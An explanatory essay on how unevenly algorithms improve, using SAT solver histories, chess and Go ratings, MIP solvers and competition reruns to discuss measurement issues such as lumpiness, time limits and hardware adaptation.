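# How unevenly algorithms improve: evidence from SAT solving, factoring and physics simulation

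## What algorithmic progress means and how its unevenness is measured

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and a computer program expresses that procedure in a form a machine can follow. Sherry and Thompson, in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), describe algorithms as central to computer science because they determine which calculations a machine carries out. Two programs can return the same answer even though one needs a million times as many calculations as the other. A better algorithm can therefore complete a task with fewer calculations on the same machine.

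*Algorithmic progress* is a fall in the computation needed to do the same task equally well, with the hardware held fixed. *Hardware progress* is a fall in the time or cost of the same computation due to better machines. Users normally run newer programs on newer computers, so they see only the combined effect. Separating the two requires a task that people have timed, or kept records of, for decades. SAT solving, integer factoring and physics simulation all have such records.

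### The three tasks

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true or false to its variables. Suppose a host wants Ann or Bob at dinner, will invite Ann only if Carol comes too, and won't invite Bob and Carol together. Each guest is a variable that is true if the guest is invited. There are eight possible guest lists, and inviting Bob alone meets every condition, so the answer is yes. With a hundred variables there are more than 10^30 combinations, far too many to try one by one, and the formulas engineers write to check a chip design can have millions of variables. A program that solves SAT problems is called a SAT solver, and each formula it is given is an *instance*.

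Factoring means finding the whole numbers that multiply to give a larger one. It is easy to multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 alone takes a search. The difference in difficulty grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A computer multiplies two 100-digit primes almost instantly, while trying every possible divisor of the 200-digit result would take longer than the age of the universe. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty, which is one reason people keep public records of the largest numbers factored. A single multiplication checks the answer, so it is easy to tell whether two methods did the job equally well.

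A physics simulation uses equations to compute how a physical system behaves, such as air over a wing, plasma in a fusion reactor or the atoms of a magnet. A computer cannot treat every point in space, so a typical program lays a grid over the system and advances it in short time steps. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many points and often requires time steps half as long, in which case the work grows sixteenfold. The results are approximate, so a fair comparison of two methods has to hold accuracy fixed, because a program that runs ten times faster but gives a worse answer may be no better.

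### Separating methods from machines

The direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to run an old program and a new one on the same computer, so that only the method differs. In this *fixed-hardware comparison*, the *speedup* is the old program's running time divided by the new one's on the same task. If the old program takes an hour and the new one takes three minutes, the speedup is 20.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared old solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one. They used a set of 200 formulas, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 solved between 71 and 93 of the formulas on a 2019 computer, while three solvers from 2016 to 2019 solved between 77 and 106 on a 1999 computer. On that set, two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better machines, or slightly more.

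Such experiments can be hard to arrange. Fichte and colleagues found that the source code of one leading early solver was apparently lost, and that another would not run on any recent version of Linux. When a rerun is impossible, analysts divide the total improvement by the improvement in hardware. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) provides figures for mixed-integer programming (MIP), which means optimising a linear goal under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Over about twenty years, hardware became about 20 times faster for this work and the methods about 50 times faster, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times. Someone who knew only the total and the hardware improvement could divide 1,000 by 20 to recover the 50.

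The weak point of this estimate is the 20-fold hardware gain, which is an average. When Koch and colleagues moved unchanged old code from an old machine to a new one, the speedup ranged from about 15-fold to more than 45-fold depending on the instance. Dividing the total 1,000-fold speedup by 15 gives a 67-fold gain from better methods, while dividing it by 45 gives a 22-fold gain. Estimates made by division should have an error bar at least that wide, but they rarely include one.

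Both approaches also have trouble with instances that the old solvers never finish, because there is no old running time to compare. Koch and colleagues had 149 instances that none of the old solvers could finish in 24 hours. The speedup on such an instance has no definite value, and they point out that an analyst could produce any average by adding more of these instances and giving the old solvers a longer time limit. They reported these instances separately, which seems the right choice, but their factor of 50 therefore leaves out the cases where the methods improved most.

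Measured progress can also depend on the hardware used for the comparison. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, notes that programmers tune software to the computers of their day, so some of the apparent improvement in software comes from adapting it to bigger machines. He offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the two effects. In his made-up example, a modern chess program might beat an old one using 1 percent of the old hardware, a 100-fold saving, while the old program might need 10,000 times the modern hardware to match the modern one. Both figures would be valid measurements of progress between the same two programs.

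### Why gains are counted in logarithms

Improvements multiply, so two tenfold speedups make a hundredfold one, and a better method on a better machine gives the product of the two gains. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so 100 has logarithm 2 and 1,000 has logarithm 3. Robert Bixby, who developed the CPLEX solver, and his co-authors added gains this way in a study that Koch and colleagues quote: three orders of magnitude from machines and three from algorithms "add up to six". A model that once took a year could then finish in under 30 seconds, a speedup of about a million times.

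A more important reason to use logarithms when judging unevenness is that other scales can make steady progress look like a burst. If a program's running time is halved ten times, from 1,024 seconds to one, the first halving accounts for 512 of the 1,023 seconds saved and the last for only one. Measured in runs per hour, however, the last halving accounts for about half of the total gain. The same steady progress looks like an early burst on the first scale and a late burst on the second. On a logarithmic scale, each halving contributes one tenth of the gain. Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), argues more generally that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other, so a claim about bursts means little without a stated scale.

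With the scale fixed, the remaining terms are short. A *jump* is one new method or version that makes the same task at least ten times cheaper on the same hardware. The threshold of ten is a convention. *Lumpiness* is the share of a series' total gain, counted in logarithms, that came from its few largest steps. The word follows the economist Robin Hanson, who asks, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, whether progress in AI will be "lumpy", arriving in large chunks, or will come in a steadier stream. For a series with a total gain S whose k largest steps are speedups s₁ to s_k, lumpiness is

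(log s₁ + … + log s_k) / log S.

Two tasks could each come to need about 1,000 times less computation over ten years in different ways. The computation needed for one might halve every year, while the other might have a single 500-fold reduction and one halving.

| | Ten doublings | One 500-fold step and one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 1,024-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Total gain, base-10 logarithm | 3.01 | 3.00 |
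| Largest step, base-10 logarithm | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Lumpiness, largest step only | 10% | 90% |
| Lumpiness, two largest steps | 20% | 100% |
| Jumps | none | one |

The last column shows why a lumpiness figure must be reported with the number of steps it counts. A series with only two steps always scores 100 percent on its two largest, whatever their sizes. Sparse records also inflate the figure. Someone who measured the steady task only every five years would see two 32-fold steps and compute a lumpiness of 50 percent, where yearly data give 10 percent. Those steps would look like jumps, although no single version brought more than a doubling.

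*Years of trend* measures a step by the number of years the earlier rate of progress would have needed to produce it. Suppose that in the uneven series the doubling took nine years and the 500-fold step came in the tenth. A 500-fold gain is about nine doublings, which would have taken about 81 years at the earlier rate. If the same step had followed yearly doublings, it would equal only about nine years of trend. The step saves users the same amount of computing in both cases, but it should surprise them more in the first.

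The measure comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that looked for abrupt progress in technologies from bridges to explosives. In the worked example in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 over five years, which is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts subtracts the five years that actually passed and records a discontinuity of 95 years, but "years of trend" here means the full 100. The project's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that an average of 16 percent of the logarithmic progress in 38 trends came from steps that were equal to at least a century of earlier progress and clearly broke with the trend. The researchers treat their results as a loose upper bound for technology in general because they had looked for abrupt cases.

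Averaging, by contrast, makes uneven progress look smooth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes part of the smoothness of one well-known record of solver progress to its pooling of many problems of varying difficulty. If performance on each of a hundred problems jumps once, but in different years, the average can rise almost in a straight line.

### Grace's 2013 survey

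Katja Grace made the first broad attempt to compare such records while she was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI released the work on 2 August 2013, according to its blog. Grace looked at solvers and chess programs because she was interested in a question about machine intelligence. If the most intelligent minds are someday software, they may improve as fast as their algorithms do, and might then improve the algorithms themselves, a scenario called an intelligence explosion. The typical speed of algorithmic progress would help in estimating how long this process takes. The size of the jumps would help in judging how abrupt it is, and whether a small group with one good idea could gain and keep a lead over everyone else. Grace cautions that more capable researchers and much larger investment could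 make later progress faster than anything in the record.

MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defines algorithmic progress as better performance for a fixed amount of hardware. The same idea can be expressed as less computation for a fixed task, but MIRI's version suits chess, which has no natural fixed task to time.

Grace calls *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* "a collection of first glances". She used competition results, archived rating lists, tables of records, slides by the makers of commercial solvers and emails from researchers. Where no rerun existed, she estimated algorithmic progress by subtracting a rough allowance for hardware from overall progress. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the survey thought the domains were mostly those with the most easily available data, and Grace warns that several series are well known because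 progress in them was fast.

| Domain | Headline finding | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | small, on similar machines |
| Chess and Go | about 50 Elo points a year; about one stone a year | around half, from noisy estimates |
| Factoring | record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulation | rapid gains in simulations picked to show them | around half |
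| Operations research | some MIP solvers doubled in speed each year | none, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy, with some faster vision tasks | no estimate |

Grace concluded that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. She does not name the scale, but a logarithmic one fits her comparisons best. On that scale, if better hardware improved performance on a task 1,000-fold, better algorithms improved it by a further factor of 32 to 1,000. The range is wide and rests on only a handful of domains. AI Impacts, which Grace later co-founded, added "with low confidence" when it restated the figure in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017).

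Grace writes in the survey's abstract that improvements tend to be incremental and form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years", but the body of the survey includes many bursts of progress. Some versions of a MIP solver brought more than five times as much progress as others. Solution times for one group of SAT instances fell almost three times as fast in one two-year period as in the previous one. For computer vision, she quotes the researcher Yann LeCun on the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, where Geoffrey Hinton's team reached an error rate of about 15 percent while everyone else was at about 25 percent.

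The two descriptions can both be true, since a curve drawn through yearly averages hides much of the variation. But Grace judged progress "relatively smooth" by eye and did not compute any measure of lumpiness. In her conclusions, she calls the simulation data ambiguous on this point and the MIP data small. The abstract's sentence is therefore weak evidence about how often a single idea transforms performance.

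### Chess and Go

The chess record shows that one series can contain both a smooth trend and a burst. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and a higher rating means a better chance of winning (Our World in Data, 2024). A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64 percent, and a 200-point lead to about 76 percent. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts) lists the program Rybka at 2,902 in 2006, just above the best human rating of the time, Garry Kasparov's 2,851.

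Grace found that the best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard machines, recorded a fairly even climb from 1985 to 2007. How much of the gain came from hardware is uncertain. According to folklore among chess programmers, doubling processor speed adds 60 points. Grace uses a change of machines on the Swedish list to estimate the gain per doubling at 0 to 30 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would account for 30 of the 50 points a year by the folklore figure and at most 15 by Grace's. Attributing about half the gain to hardware is therefore a fair but rough guess.

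By contrast, Grace reports that nearly all the software progress after 2006 came in one jump, around the arrival of Deep Rybka 3 in 2008. The Swedish testers moved to faster computers at the same time, which by itself raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Two other rating lists did not change hardware and also show a large rise, so the program accounts for a good part of the gain. On equal hardware, an early version of Rybka and a late one were about 200 points apart. That is equivalent to roughly ten times the computation at 60 points per doubling, which is the threshold for a jump in the strict sense, and a hundred times at 30 points per doubling. The conversion is too imprecise to show whether the improvement met that threshold, and the 200 points span several versions.

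The 2008 step on the Swedish list was modest compared with the long trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts it four years ahead of trend, partly because of the new machines, and finds no step as large as ten years between 1984 and 2018. The standstill that Grace saw after 2008 did not last. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares two versions of the program Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021, which are 379 points apart on a common rating list. That is about 47 points a year, close to the old pace. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while comparable desktop processors had become about eight times faster. This amounts to five doublings for software and three for hardware, although the test covered only very fast games.

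The natural unit of strength in Go is the handicap stone, an extra stone that a weaker player places on the board before play begins. The number needed for an even game measures the gap between two players. Grace estimates that programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, with hardware again responsible for perhaps half. The gains were uneven. In the Ing challenge, an annual contest against strong young players that ran until 2000, the handicap at which a program could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and at another point it stayed the same for three years. The rules exaggerate this unevenness somewhat, because the contest recorded progress only in steps of two stones. Nobody kept good records of the machines the programs ran on.

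Go programs have since improved far beyond that series, but their progress is hard to fit to the definitions. A commenter on Christiano's post points to KataGo, a program built on a neural network, which holds a strong amateur rank on one server while running on a single processor core and barely searching ahead. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. This is an enormous algorithmic gain if measured by the computation needed to play a game. But the network learned by playing vast numbers of games against itself, on hardware that did not exist when the older programs were written, and the commenter attributes most of the improvement to that hardware. A fixed-hardware comparison that times only the finished program leaves out the computation used to train it.

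## SAT solvers: the ideas that made them faster and what the timings show

SAT solving has cleaner records than chess or Go. Researchers have held a regular SAT Competition since 2002, in which every solver gets the same formulas, the same kind of machine and the same time limit. Enough old solvers are also still available for researchers to rerun them. Knowing roughly how a solver works makes the timings easier to interpret, because many of the largest speedups came from avoiding the same kind of wasted work.

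### Backtracking and clause learning

A solver receives a formula as a list of *clauses*. Each clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. Suppose the host from the earlier dinner example now has six possible guests and five rules:

1. If Ann and Dave both come, Eve must come too.
2. Ann, Dave and Eve cannot all come.
3. If Ann comes without Dave, Frank must come.
4. If Ann comes without Dave, Frank stays away.
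5. Bob or Carol must come.

Rule 1 is the clause "Ann stays away, or Dave stays away, or Eve comes", and the other rules translate in the same way.

Until the late 1990s the dominant method was a backtracking search called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable and then works out which other values the clauses force, a step called *propagation*. When all but one of the conditions in a clause have failed, the last one must hold, which can force more values in turn. If propagation leads to a contradiction, the solver returns to its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

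Suppose the solver takes the guests in alphabetical order and always tries inviting each one before trying to leave them out. It invites Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave. Rule 1 then forces Eve in while rule 2 keeps her out, so the solver goes back and leaves Dave out. Now rule 3 forces Frank in while rule 4 keeps him out. The solver drops Carol and reaches the same two contradictions. It then drops Bob, so rule 5 forces Carol back in, and it reaches both contradictions a third time. After these six dead ends, the solver drops Ann, and the remaining rules are then easy to satisfy.

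Bob and Carol had nothing to do with the problem. If twenty guests with no rules about them had come between Ann and Dave, the solver would have hit about two million dead ends before it reconsidered Ann.

*Conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL) avoids the repetition by working out why each dead end happened. On the same formula it proceeds as follows:

1. Decide: the solver invites Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave, one guess at a time.
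2. Propagate: rule 1 forces Eve in.
3. Meet a conflict: rule 2 fails.
4. Learn a clause: the solver traces Eve's invitation back to the guesses behind it, which are Ann and Dave. It adds a new rule, "Ann stays away or Dave stays away".
5. Jump back: the solver undoes its guesses about Dave, Carol and Bob in one go and returns to the point where it had invited only Ann. The new rule now forces Dave out.

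Rule 3 then forces Frank in and rule 4 fails, which is the second conflict. This time every cause leads back to Ann, so the solver learns "Ann stays away" and soon finds a guest list. It hit two dead ends instead of six, and would still hit only two with the twenty extra guests.

Step 4 uses a rule of logic called resolution. Let A stand for "Ann comes", ¬A for "Ann stays away" and ∨ for "or". Rules 1 and 2 are then (¬A ∨ ¬D ∨ E) and (¬A ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬E). Eve either comes or stays away, so one of the other conditions must hold, which gives (¬A ∨ ¬D). If a chain of such steps ends in a contradiction that depends on no guesses, the formula has no solution and the chain proves it. Competition organisers require these proofs. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports time limits of 5,000 seconds per formula for solvers and 45,000 for the proof checker.

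CDCL's speedup over backtracking depends on the formula. It reduces the number of dead ends threefold in the small example and about a millionfold with the extra guests. CDCL also handles some formulas badly. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) gives the example of parity constraints, which fix whether the number of true variables is odd or even. CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for these, while Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous linear equations, takes polynomial time.

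### What each later idea saved

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces the main additions to SAT solvers over three decades. CDCL began with GRASP, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented in 1996. GRASP avoided repeating dead ends, but each step was slow. Every time it chose a variable, it had to recalculate which guess would satisfy the most clauses.

Chaff (2001) made each step of the search much faster. A clause with fifty conditions cannot force a value until forty-nine of them have failed, so most checks of it are wasted. Chaff *watches* only two conditions in each clause and checks the clause again only when one of them fails. It then looks for another condition to watch, and the clause forces a value only if there is none. The watched conditions don't need updating when the solver undoes a guess. Chaff also chose variables by *activity*, a score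 that rises when a variable takes part in a conflict and otherwise fades. These scores take very little computation to maintain, and they keep the search on the part of the formula involved in recent conflicts.

A *restart* discards all current guesses but keeps the learned clauses and the scores, so the solver spends less time exploring the consequences of a bad early guess. Restarts were still mostly random around 2003. RSat, which won in 2007, restarted rapidly and stored each variable's last value so that it could soon return to a similar position if the earlier one had been promising. Both techniques then became standard.

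Other programmers shortened the formula before the search began. SatELite, a simplifier from 2005, removes a variable by replacing the clauses that contain it with combinations of those clauses that don't, as long as this doesn't make the formula too long. SatELite and MiniSat, a compact CDCL solver, together won that year's competition by a big margin.

Learning also adds work, because every learned clause is one more to propagate through, so a solver has to throw most of them away. Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon's Glucose (2009) scores each clause by the number of separate guesses its conditions depended on when the solver learned it. "Ann stays away or Dave stays away" depended on two guesses, so it scores 2. Clauses with low scores tend to be useful again, so Glucose aggressively deletes the others. Versions of it won SAT competitions in 2011 and 2012.

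Also in 2009, PrecoSAT won with simplification that continued during the search, so it could use facts the solver had already learned. Biere and colleagues note that it is hard to decide when to run each simplification and for how long. MapleSAT, the winner in 2016, alternated between a mode with few restarts, which suits formulas that have a solution, and a mode with many, which suits formulas that have none.

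Kissat (2020) has fewer simplification techniques than its predecessor CaDiCaL, but runs them more aggressively. It also borrows from local search, a method that starts with a complete assignment and flips single variables to reduce the number of broken clauses. Later versions changed how the solver chooses variables and added random walks. A new version won all three gold medals in the main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, and the runners-up were descendants of earlier versions of Kissat. Small improvements spread quickly and leads rarely last when most rivals build on one group's open code.

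### How much each idea contributed

The direct test would be to remove one feature at a time from a modern solver. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva ran experiments on what individual enhancements contribute to modern solvers. *Time Leap Challenge*, by Fichte and colleagues, cites that work and also reports tests of a set of solvers by Donald Knuth. Comparing Knuth's solvers comes close to removing one feature at a time. He wrote a backtracking solver, a version with look-ahead (which tries out the consequences of a guess before committing to it), a CDCL solver and a separate preprocessor, all in the same style and without hardware tricks. The table gives the number of formulas solved out of 200 on a 2019 computer, with 15 minutes for each.

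| Knuth's solver | Alone | With preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4 | 45 |
| Backtracking with look-ahead | 20 | 15 |
| CDCL | 98 | 104 |

Clause learning and the techniques that come with it account for most of the difference. Adding the preprocessor let the backtracking solver solve 41 more formulas, but CDCL only six more. If a history credits each idea with the gain it brought when it arrived, the credit will therefore depend on the order in which the ideas arrived. The small numbers in the table are not very reliable, though. The plain backtracking solver solved six formulas on a 1999 computer but only four on the faster one, when it should have solved at least as many.

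### The leap of the 1990s

Marques-Silva obtained the most dramatic timings by running solvers from different years on nine benchmark problems. Grace reproduces them in her survey. The table shows the times in seconds for six of the problems, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

| Solver | ssa2670-136 | bf1355-638 | design_1 | 4pipe_4_ooo | fifo8_300 | w08_15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSIT (1994) | 13.57 | 310.93 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
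| GRASP (1996) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 34.55 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Chaff (2003) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17.47 | 348.5 | timeout |
| MiniSat (2003) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 110.97 | 53.66 | 99.1 |
| PicoSAT (2008) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 44.95 | 39.31 | 71.89 |

The arrival of clause learning was a jump by any reasonable threshold for one formula, whose solving time fell from 310.93 seconds with the 1994 solver to 0.02 with the 1996 solver, a speedup of about 15,000. It is unclear whether Marques-Silva ran the old solvers on old machines or on a modern one, but two years of hardware progress would explain a factor of two or three at most. An earlier table of his gives 1,805.21 and 0.11 seconds for the same formula and years, which is nearly the same ratio.

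Later gains were smaller. On ssa2670-136, GRASP accounts for about 57 percent of the total speedup up to 2008, measured on a logarithmic scale, and Chaff for most of the rest. PicoSAT was between 1.4 and 2.5 times as fast as MiniSat on the three harder instances that both solved, and slower on the easy ones.

The earlier table probably overstates typical progress. Grace notes that Marques-Silva, who co-wrote GRASP, selected its instances to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. But he also included formulas that no solver could finish, such as c6288.

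### How time limits distort the record

Many of the apparent leaps in SAT records are changes from "timed out" to "solved", which can result from gradual progress. For example, if a formula takes 64,000 seconds at first and half as long each year after that, an annual competition with a limit of 5,000 seconds would record it as "timed out" for four years and "solved" in the fifth.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
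|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time (seconds) | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Recorded result | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The record would show no progress for three years and then a breakthrough. Time limits can also hide real jumps in speed. A new method that cut the time from 8,000,000 seconds to 8,000 would not show up in the results, because both times exceed the limit. A cut from 50 seconds to half a second would not show up either if people only counted solved formulas.

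A timeout still gives a lower bound on the speedup. One formula in Marques-Silva's earlier table took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.21 seconds in 1996, so the speedup was at least 14,000-fold and not an artifact of the time limit. Another was unsolved in 1994, 1996 and 1998 but took 2.9 seconds in 2001, at least a thousandfold improvement in three years. The table doesn't show whether that improvement came from one solver or several, or how much solvers improved on the formula while it was still timing out.

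The distortion is larger when many formulas have similar difficulty. If a hundred formulas each need 5,500 seconds, a solver that is 10 percent faster will solve all of them within the limit. Competition organisers look for formulas that are neither trivial nor too hard to solve, so solving times probably cluster somewhat around the limit.

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. The ratio between two PAR-2 scores is a poor estimate of a speedup because the scores mostly reflect timeouts. The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas and scored 2,265 seconds, according to Codel and colleagues. The 73 unsolved formulas, counted at 10,000 seconds each, contributed 1,825 seconds of that average, or about 80 percent.

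### The competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011

To avoid the problem, Grace compared running times on formulas that at least one solver had solved in each of two consecutive competitions. There were 189 of these among the industrial formulas (which come from practical applications) and the handcrafted ones. For each formula, she divided the fastest time in the later competition by the fastest time in the earlier one. A ratio of 0.5 means the formula took half as long to solve two years later.

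| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instances | 138 | 51 | 189 |
| Mean time ratio over two years | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Reduction in time per year | 13% | 36% | 19% |

If solving time falls 19 percent a year, a tenfold speedup takes about eleven years. The faster progress in the second interval was measured on only 51 instances. The organisers also switched machines in 2011. The new ones had newer processors with a slightly lower clock speed, four times as much cache and sixteen times as much memory. Grace thinks the difference between the two intervals is probably much larger than the new hardware can explain, but she doesn't estimate the hardware's effect.

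The speedup varied widely from formula to formula. The ratios of new to old running time spread almost evenly between zero and one, and a few formulas took two to ten times longer than before. An even spread would put nearly one formula in ten below 0.1, which is a speedup of more than tenfold within two years. Some of these cases may be real jumps for particular kinds of formula. Others must be luck, since a SAT solver's running time can depend on a few early guesses, and the formulas that became ten times slower show that such swings can be as large as tenfold.

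Averaging the ratios also understates progress on a logarithmic scale, because a thousandfold speedup lowers the mean barely more than a tenfold one. If the ratios were spread evenly between zero and one, their ordinary mean would be 0.5, a twofold speedup, while their geometric mean would be 0.37, a speedup of 2.7.

Solving times fell by 24 percent a year for formulas that initially took over 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent for those that took less than a second. Progress on the hardest formulas was thus faster than the overall average, though not dramatically.

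Grace also looked at 25 types of randomly generated formula. The organisers used new formulas each time, so nobody could have tuned a solver to them in advance. Half of the random formulas have no solution, and the median would switch between the two halves, so she instead compared times across years at the 25th and 75th percentiles of difficulty within each type. The time fell by 12 percent a year at the 25th percentile and by 29 percent at the 75th.

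The overall figures in her tables run from 12 to 29 percent a year, but her summary says 5 to 15 percent, and she does not explain the discrepancy. Expressing the table figures as gains in speed widens the gap, since 12 to 29 percent less time means 14 to 41 percent more speed. The tables deserve more weight, because a reader can follow how she computed them, and she argues that her weighting underestimates the true rate. People quote the summary figure, which probably makes SAT progress in those years look slower than it was.

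### Rerunning old solvers

Competition results cover short intervals. For longer ones, somebody has to get the old programs running again, and two groups have done so.

Fichte and colleagues used a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. They ran both the old and the new solvers on each computer, and limited every run to 512 MB of memory, which was typical of the older period. The table gives the average number of formulas solved out of 200.

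| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Better methods alone added 41 solved formulas and better machines alone added 27, but the two together added 138. Part of the excess over the sum of 68 comes from counting solved formulas instead of measuring speed. The set was sampled so that difficulty follows a bell curve, so a solver's count rises steeply once it is fast enough to solve formulas of medium difficulty.

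Modern solvers also need modern machines to perform well. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most formulas on the new computer, with 195, but on the old one it solved 77, fewer than the 84 solved by MiniSat from 2008. The 2019 version of another solver, Lingeling, also did worse on the old machine than its 2011 and 2013 versions. Fichte and colleagues suspect that the causes are data structures, restart policies and tuning for recent hardware. Christiano suspected the same kind of adaptation to hardware in chess programs.

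The results for other solvers also suggest when the progress came. On the 2019 computer, the best solver from 2003 finished 93 formulas and MiniSat from 2008 finished 178, so most of the gain on this set came by 2008. The set has only 200 formulas, which left later solvers little room to do better. It also draws on competitions from 2009 and 2012, so its difficulty may suit solvers of MiniSat's generation.

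The larger rerun is the SAT Museum. Biere and colleagues collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of which had won competitions, and repaired the code so that it would compile. They ran every solver on identical machines, with 5,000 seconds per formula, on 2,000 formulas from the benchmark sets of six competitions between 2002 and 2022. With minor exceptions, newer solvers solved more formulas on every set, even the 2002 set, which recent developers are unlikely to have tuned their programs for.

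Biere and colleagues call the Time Leap Challenge "bogus". Fichte and colleagues had run the old programs unmodified and had not checked their answers, some of which were wrong. The 2001 version of Chaff declared one formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second, without making a guess, although the formula has no solution. GRASP made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues found 16 such discrepancies across the two teams and conclude that a corrected count would favour the new solvers much more. Wrong answers from old solvers inflate the apparent contribution of hardware, so the near-tie in the original experiment probably overstates that contribution.

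In "The SAT Museum", Biere and colleagues describe the yearly improvement as mostly slow, with "performance jumps" every three to five years. The clearest jump came around 2005 and 2006, with preprocessing. Another appears in 2016 on the older benchmark sets, but in 2019 on the sets from 2021 and 2022. When they grouped the solvers by how similar their running times were, the groups also split at the arrival of preprocessing and at 2016.

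These are jumps in the number of formulas solved within the limit, and the paper gives no speedups for them. Some may be tenfold speedups, and others may be small ones that brought many formulas within the limit. One of the jumps moves by three years when the formulas change, which suggests that the choice of formulas matters a good deal. Under the definition used here, the Museum's plots therefore don't establish any jump after 2001, though they show that progress was uneven.

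Researchers disagree about whether there has been a breakthrough since the early 2000s. The Museum is partly a reply to Sakallah and Marques-Silva, who have both argued that there has been none in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they organise or compete in the SAT Competition and have an interest in the result. They also mention some evidence against their view from Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who tested the winners from 2016 to 2020 inside programs for an optimisation version of SAT, where the solver solves a long series of related problems. The newer solvers were no better than MiniSat there, except on two families of formulas. The two views are closer than they sound, because newer solvers clearly handle more competition formulas, but nothing since Chaff has changed what SAT solvers can do as much as clause learning did.

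### Solvers improved by language models

Recent competitions continue the pattern of small steps. Codel and colleagues report that AE-Kissat-MAB won in 2025 with 327 formulas solved, against 321 for the runner-up. Its advantage came entirely from formulas that have a solution, of which it solved 173 and the runner-up 163. It was not among the top three on formulas without a solution. Its developers had taken a new approach, using language models to help optimise an existing version of Kissat.

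*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) went further with SATLUTION, a system in which language models edit an entire solver of tens of thousands of lines. The system started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one model planned a change and another wrote the code. The system then checked the new solver's answers and proofs, and timed it on that competition's 400 formulas. This took about an hour on 800 computers. The system discarded versions that crashed, gave wrong answers or became much slower.

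After 70 cycles, the best three versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition's formulas, which the system had never used. The competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. Progress was fast in the first five to ten cycles, when the models combined the strengths of the five original solvers. Later gains were small and diminishing.

Solving an extra 13 formulas may represent more than a 4 percent gain in speed, because the last few formulas take so much processor time. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, reports results that illustrate this. The group's parallel solver finished 300 formulas with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds for each. With 800 cores and 200 seconds, which is five times as much processor time, it finished 301. Part of the reason the gain was so small is that using so many cores at once is inefficient.

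Even so, SATLUTION's gain built up over dozens of versions, and Yu and colleagues describe the trajectory as smooth. They could not attribute the gain to particular ideas because the changes added more than 10,000 lines of interdependent code. Someone who saw only the first and last versions would record the gain as a single step. As language models make it possible to produce dozens of versions between annual competitions, the competition results will become a coarser record of how progress happens.

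Green and colleagues obtained much larger speedups by giving up generality. They divided 31,809 competition formulas into 189 families by origin and asked a coding agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) to write a solver for each family from scratch. They gave the agent 80 percent of each family's formulas as a training set and kept the rest for testing. Producing a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. They compared each solver with whichever of the four overall competition winners from 2023 to 2026 had done best on that family's training set.

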